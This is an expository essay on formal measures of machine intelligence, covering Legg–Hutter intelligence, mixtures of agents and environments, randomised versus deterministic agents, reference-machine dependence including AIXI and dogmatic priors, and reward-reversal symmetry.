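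In general, the score is linear under mixing, so mixing in a better agent with weight w raises it by w times the difference between the two agents' scores. A search that moves by mixing can therefore keep improving until it reaches the maximum score. A search that adjusts action probabilities in small steps, as many learning algorithms do, may get stuck before then, because the score is not linear in those probabilities. The formula above is linear in p when q is fixed and linear in q when p is fixed, but the product pq makes it curve when both change. Such a function is called multilinear. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same property of a different objective to conclude that deterministic policies can reach that objective's maximum.

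### Do agents need random number generators?

Alexander and colleagues conclude from their theorem on extrema that "nothing is gained by allowing agents to invoke genuine random number generators", such as expensive quantum devices. The theorem alone doesn't support this, because it covers only strict extrema, which may not exist. The proposition about splitting an agent at one history gives better support. Wherever an agent randomises, its score is an average over versions that each commit to one action there, so at least one version scores as high or higher. One can keep that version and repeat the step at the next history.

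This procedure works if the agent randomises after finitely many histories, but it can fail if there are infinitely many. Imagine a game in which the agent may stop at any turn, and stopping at turn n pays 1 with probability 1 − 1/n. An agent that stops with probability 1/2 at each turn earns about 0.31 on average. At every turn, waiting is better than stopping, so the procedure always chooses to wait. The resulting agent never stops and earns nothing. Yet a deterministic agent that stops at turn 2 earns 0.5. (This game has no best agent, since stopping one turn later always pays more.)

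Kuhn's theorem offers a more reliable argument. *Different Strokes in Randomised Strategies* (2022) explains that the theorem converts a randomised agent into an equivalent lottery over deterministic agents, and the reverse, provided that a lottery may include infinitely many of them. If expected running totals always stay between −1 and 1, the randomised agent's score is the average over its lottery, and at least one deterministic agent scores as high as that average. The remark is then correct for weighted intelligence measures.

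That deterministic agent is hard to find, because choosing the better of two versions requires comparing their Legg–Hutter intelligence, which is not computable. Leike and Hutter prove that, with discounted rewards, computable deterministic agents can come arbitrarily close to any deterministic agent's score, because a lookup table can store that agent's first k moves and later rewards contribute little. Building the table still requires knowing which moves to store.

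The remark also depends on perfect memory. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 1 if the first two actions differ, and an agent reacts only to its latest observation, which is blank both times. A deterministic agent repeats its first action and gets 0, while one that flips a fair coin for each action gets 0.5 on average. *Different Strokes in Randomised Strategies* shows more generally that Kuhn's equivalence fails for strategies with finite memory, the only kind a real machine can have.

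Randomness can also help when the score is not an average. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that worst-case results typically rely on mixed strategies, although a deterministic policy is enough in any known environment of the standard kind. In the matching games, a deterministic agent's first action earns nothing in one of the two games, so the agent earns at most 0.9 in its worse game. The equal mixture of the two adaptive agents earns 0.95 in both.

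GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* that training on expected reward tends to settle on a single behaviour, which is a drawback when developers want a language model to produce a range of creative answers. They instead draw a reward function at random, sample several answers independently and count only the best one. Suppose there are two answers and two equally likely reward functions, each of which gives a reward of 1 to a different answer. With two samples, a model that always gives the same answer scores 0.5 on average, while one that picks between the answers with equal probability scores 0.75 and is the unique optimum.

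## Can one environment replace a whole intelligence measure, and which one should it be?

The mixture rule also works for environments. Alexander and colleagues define a mixture environment, which behaves as if one of several environments had been chosen at random at the start and kept throughout. Under mild conditions, an agent's value in the mixture is the weighted average of its values in those environments. An intelligence measure is also a weighted sum of an agent's values across environments, so a single mixture environment can often replace it.

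### Mixing environments

For an environment μ_i and a history h, let Q_i(h) be the product of the probabilities that μ_i gives to the percepts in h. If the weights w_i add up to 1, the mixture environment sends percept x after history h with probability

Σ_i w_i Q_i(hx) / Σ_i w_i Q_i(h).

This is the rule for mixing agents with percepts in place of actions, except that the list of members may now be infinite.

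With equal weights, the two matching games become one game in which a hidden fair coin toss selects game A or game B at the start. Whichever action the agent takes first, it earns 0.1 or nothing, each with probability 1/2. That reward shows which game was selected: if a earned 0.1 or b earned nothing, the mixture behaves as game A from then on, and otherwise as game B. "Always a" therefore averages 0.5 and the agent that switches to b if unpaid averages 0.95, the same as their average scores over the two separate games. If the game tossed a fresh coin at every turn to decide which action pays, every agent would average 0.5, because past rewards would not help predict the next one.

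Alexander and colleagues prove that a single environment can replace any weighted intelligence measure that meets two conditions. The weights must add up to 1, and every environment with a positive weight must keep each agent's expected running total of rewards between −1 and 1 at every step, not just in the limit.

The first condition is easy to meet. The Legg–Hutter weights add up to less than 1, but assigning the leftover weight to an environment that always gives zero reward fixes this without changing any score.

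The second condition holds whenever rewards are never negative, because the running total never exceeds its final value. With negative rewards, an environment can give a reward of +1 a thousand times and then cancel the total. It still counts as well-behaved, since its value is 0, so Legg–Hutter intelligence gives it a positive weight. The theorem therefore doesn't directly cover Legg–Hutter intelligence as the 2023 paper defines it, with negative rewards allowed, unless such environments are left out of the sum.

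### Why running totals must stay bounded

Most of the proof repeats the one for agents, with the roles of agent and environment swapped. The difficulty comes at the end, when the number of steps grows without limit. A mixture agent has finitely many members, so the limit of the sum is the sum of the limits. This can fail for a mixture of infinitely many environments.

Alexander and colleagues use Tannery's theorem, which allows the limit and the sum to be swapped if each term always stays within a fixed bound and the bounds have a finite sum. Here the term for environment i is w_i times a running total between −1 and 1, so its size never exceeds w_i. This is enough because we can choose finitely many environments so that the rest have a combined weight of only, say, 0.001. The rest can then never shift the total by more than 0.001, and the running totals of the chosen environments all converge.

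Without the bound, an agent's value in the mixture can be undefined. In one example, environment i has weight 2^(−i) and gives nonzero rewards only during its own stretch of time, which starts after the previous environment's stretch ends. During that stretch, it gives a reward of +1 for 2^i steps and then −1 for 2^i steps, whatever the agent does. Every agent has a value of 0 in every environment, so every agent scores 0. But in the mixture, the expected running total climbs to 2^(−i) × 2^i = 1 during each stretch and then falls back to 0, so it never converges and no agent has a value.

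This example rules out the mixture but not a single environment, because one that always pays 0 gives every agent the correct score.

### What was already known

Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, had already equated their score with an agent's value in one universal mixture of environments. They justified this with the phrase "due to the linearity of V", meaning that an agent's value in a mixture is the weighted average of its values in the member environments. Hutter had stated this property in 2002, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*. Leike and Hutter credit it to his 2005 book and prove it for discounted rewards. The 2023 theorem extends the result to arbitrary weights and to undiscounted rewards that may be negative, where the limit needs more care.

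The theorem replaces infinitely many tests with a single environment, but that environment need not be computable. Suppose game A has weight p and game B has weight 1 − p. The agent "always a" then scores p, so each choice of p requires a different environment. There are uncountably many choices but only countably many programs, so for most values of p no computable environment gives the right score.

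Conversely, any well-behaved environment defines an intelligence measure if we give it all the weight. So choosing a measure largely amounts to choosing an environment.

### How much depends on the reference machine

For Legg–Hutter intelligence, the reference machine determines this choice. Switching machines changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, but *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) points out that this constant is as large as the program needed to translate between the machines. Even ten extra bits of complexity divide an environment's weight by 1,024.

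*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) observes that a suitable machine can make every agent's score depend almost entirely on any chosen environment. For instance, the machine could compute the chosen environment when given the one-bit program 0, and require ten 1s in front of every ordinary program. The chosen environment would then get a weight of 1/2, while all the others together would get at most 1/1,024.

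Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a change of machine could alter how agents compare. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, provided that the machines were simple. Leike and Hutter's results are less reassuring. AIXI has the highest possible score on its own reference machine, but they prove that:

- AIXI built on a badly chosen machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on an ordinary one.
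- AIXI built on an ordinary machine can score arbitrarily close to 0 on a badly chosen one, where other agents score close to 1.
- Any computable agent, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on some machine.

The second result needs only the heaven and hell environment. Once we know which action AIXI takes first, we can make that action lead to hell and every other action lead to heaven, then give this environment nearly all the weight.

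For the other two, Leike and Hutter use a "dogmatic prior". For any computable agent π, they build an environment that imitates the ordinary mixture as long as the agent acts as π would, but gives reward 0 forever after the first deviation. The prior gives this environment weight 100/101 and the ordinary mixture 1/101. Deviating then earns at most 1/101, just under 0.01, so AIXI copies π as long as it expects π to earn more than 0.01. The two environments look identical until AIXI deviates, so while it copies π it gets no evidence against the penalty.

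This AIXI behaves almost exactly like π, so if π does terribly on an ordinary machine, this AIXI does too. This AIXI also has the top score on its own machine, so π must score close to the top there.

A bad choice of machine does much less harm in pure prediction. When the task is to predict a computable sequence, it adds only a limited number of errors, because the predictor sees the correct symbol even when it guesses wrong. An agent, by contrast, doesn't see the reward that a rejected action would have earned.

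One could reply that these machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural. It is harder to say what a natural machine would be. One could require that the chosen machine and some standard machine can each simulate the other with a short program, but a dogmatic machine can meet this requirement. With a threshold of 0.001 instead of 0.01, it needs only ten extra bits to simulate the ordinary machine. For the ordinary machine to simulate the dogmatic one, the program needs little more than descriptions of the ordinary machine, π and the threshold, and the description of π is very short if π is an agent that does nothing. The requirement also leaves open which machine should be the standard.

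Leike and Hutter describe another attempt, by Markus Müller in 2010, to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another. Müller looked for a stable distribution over machines, but none exists.

The bad machines are all possible because a universal mixture remains universal when one environment is given extra weight. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) infers that any class of machines with desirable properties must exclude such arbitrary reweighting.

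### Symmetry between reward and punishment

Alexander and Hutter propose symmetry as one desirable property. The dual of an agent acts as the original would if the sign of every reward in the history were reversed. Every environment likewise has a reward-reversed twin, which behaves the same way but pays −r wherever the original would pay r. An agent's dual earns in one environment exactly the negative of what the agent earns in the twin:

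V(dual of π, μ) = −V(π, twin of μ).

For example, suppose an agent starts with action a, then repeats its last action after a reward and switches after a punishment. Its dual also starts with a, but it switches after a reward and repeats after a punishment. In one game, each of the first ten actions earns 0.1 if it is a and −0.1 if it is b. In the twin game, b earns 0.1 and a earns −0.1.

| Agent | Value in the game | Value in the twin | Score with equal weights |
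|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Dual | −0.8 | −1 | −0.9 |
| Equal mixture of the two | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Always a | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The agent "Always a" is self-dual (its own dual) because it ignores rewards. An agent that responds to the size of rewards but not their sign is also self-dual.

To make Legg–Hutter intelligence symmetric, Alexander and Hutter modify the reference machine. Every program must begin with one of two one-bit keywords, POS or NEG. After POS, the machine runs the rest of the program as usual. After NEG, it reverses the rewards in the history before running the program, then reverses the rewards in the output. Changing the keyword turns a program for any environment into a program for its reward-reversed twin, so twins have equal complexity and equal weight. "Always a" therefore scores 0, because it loses in each environment's twin whatever it gains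 by luck in that environment.

The paper also gives an informal argument for symmetry. The argument assumes that an agent with a nonzero score should not have the same score as its dual. Suppose an agent flips a coin at the start, then plays as π throughout if it lands heads and as the dual of π if it lands tails. Reversing all rewards swaps heads and tails, which should make no difference, so this agent should have the same score as its dual. By the assumption, that score must be 0. If it is also the average of the scores of π and its dual, the dual must score −Υ(π).

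The mixture agent turns this into a proof. Alexander and colleagues show that two conditions on a weighted intelligence measure are equivalent:

- Weak symmetry: every self-dual agent scores 0.
- Strong symmetry: the dual of every agent π scores −Υ(π).

Suppose weak symmetry holds. An equal mixture of π and its dual is self-dual, because reversing the rewards only exchanges two members with the same weight. The mixture therefore scores 0, and by the averaging rule

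½Υ(π) + ½Υ(dual of π) = 0,

which is strong symmetry. Conversely, if strong symmetry holds, a self-dual agent's score equals its own negative, so it must be 0.

### How little symmetry settles

Any well-behaved environment gives a symmetric measure if it and its twin each get half the weight. The table shows one such measure, and it is easy to build another that reverses the ranking. Suppose any first action earns 0.1. The second action earns −0.9 if it repeats the first and 0.9 if it differs, and all later rewards are 0. The original agent repeats its action and ends with −0.8. In the twin environment, it loses 0.1, switches actions and ends with −1. Its average score is therefore −0.9, while its dual scores 0.9.

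Symmetry fixes the scores of self-dual agents at 0 and makes every other agent's score the negative of its dual's, but it doesn't determine which of the two should score higher. Alexander and Hutter suggest a similar constraint, that renaming the actions should not affect scores. That doesn't help here, because both of these measures also satisfy it.

### Is dependence on the machine a defect?

Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective". *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024) goes further, arguing that complexity belongs to our interpretation of things and so may have no connection with how well an agent performs. That overstates the result, which shows only that the connection can fail on some machines.

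Alexander and Hutter are more optimistic, suggesting that different machines measure different kinds of intelligence. To measure chess ability, one could pick a machine on which chess has a very short program. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) proposes a different measure and similarly says that its dependence on a domain is "not a defect", because intelligence is always relative to some set of inputs and outputs.

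This defence works best when the domain is explicit. Readers know what a chess score covers, but they cannot tell from the specification of a universal Turing machine which environments dominate the sum. Some machines also do not correspond to a recognisable kind of intelligence, since doing nothing is almost optimal on them.

The chess proposal also conflicts with symmetry. On a symmetric machine, a game that rewards losing at chess has the same weight as chess itself. A program that ignores its rewards and plays to win is self-dual, so it scores exactly 0, however well it plays.

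*Artificiality's First Exam* proposes making the choice of reference machine less arbitrary by using a large language model. Such a model can in principle carry out any computation if it picks each word deterministically and can generate text without limit. Using one would give researchers a shared standard, but presumably one that favours whatever the model's training made easy to express.

McCane (2026), in *Intervention Complexity as a Canonical Reward and a Measure of Intelligence*, changes the rewards instead, deriving them from the environment so that nobody has to specify a goal from outside. The proposal also replaces the single score with two quantities: how close an agent comes to the best possible performance, and how quickly it improves with experience. The rewards depend on a chosen resource, such as program length, running time or energy. If the resource is the number of actions,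 intervention complexity is computable in polynomial time, but if it is program length, the measure is uncomputable without an oracle. Someone still has to choose the resource, and program length again requires choosing a reference machine.
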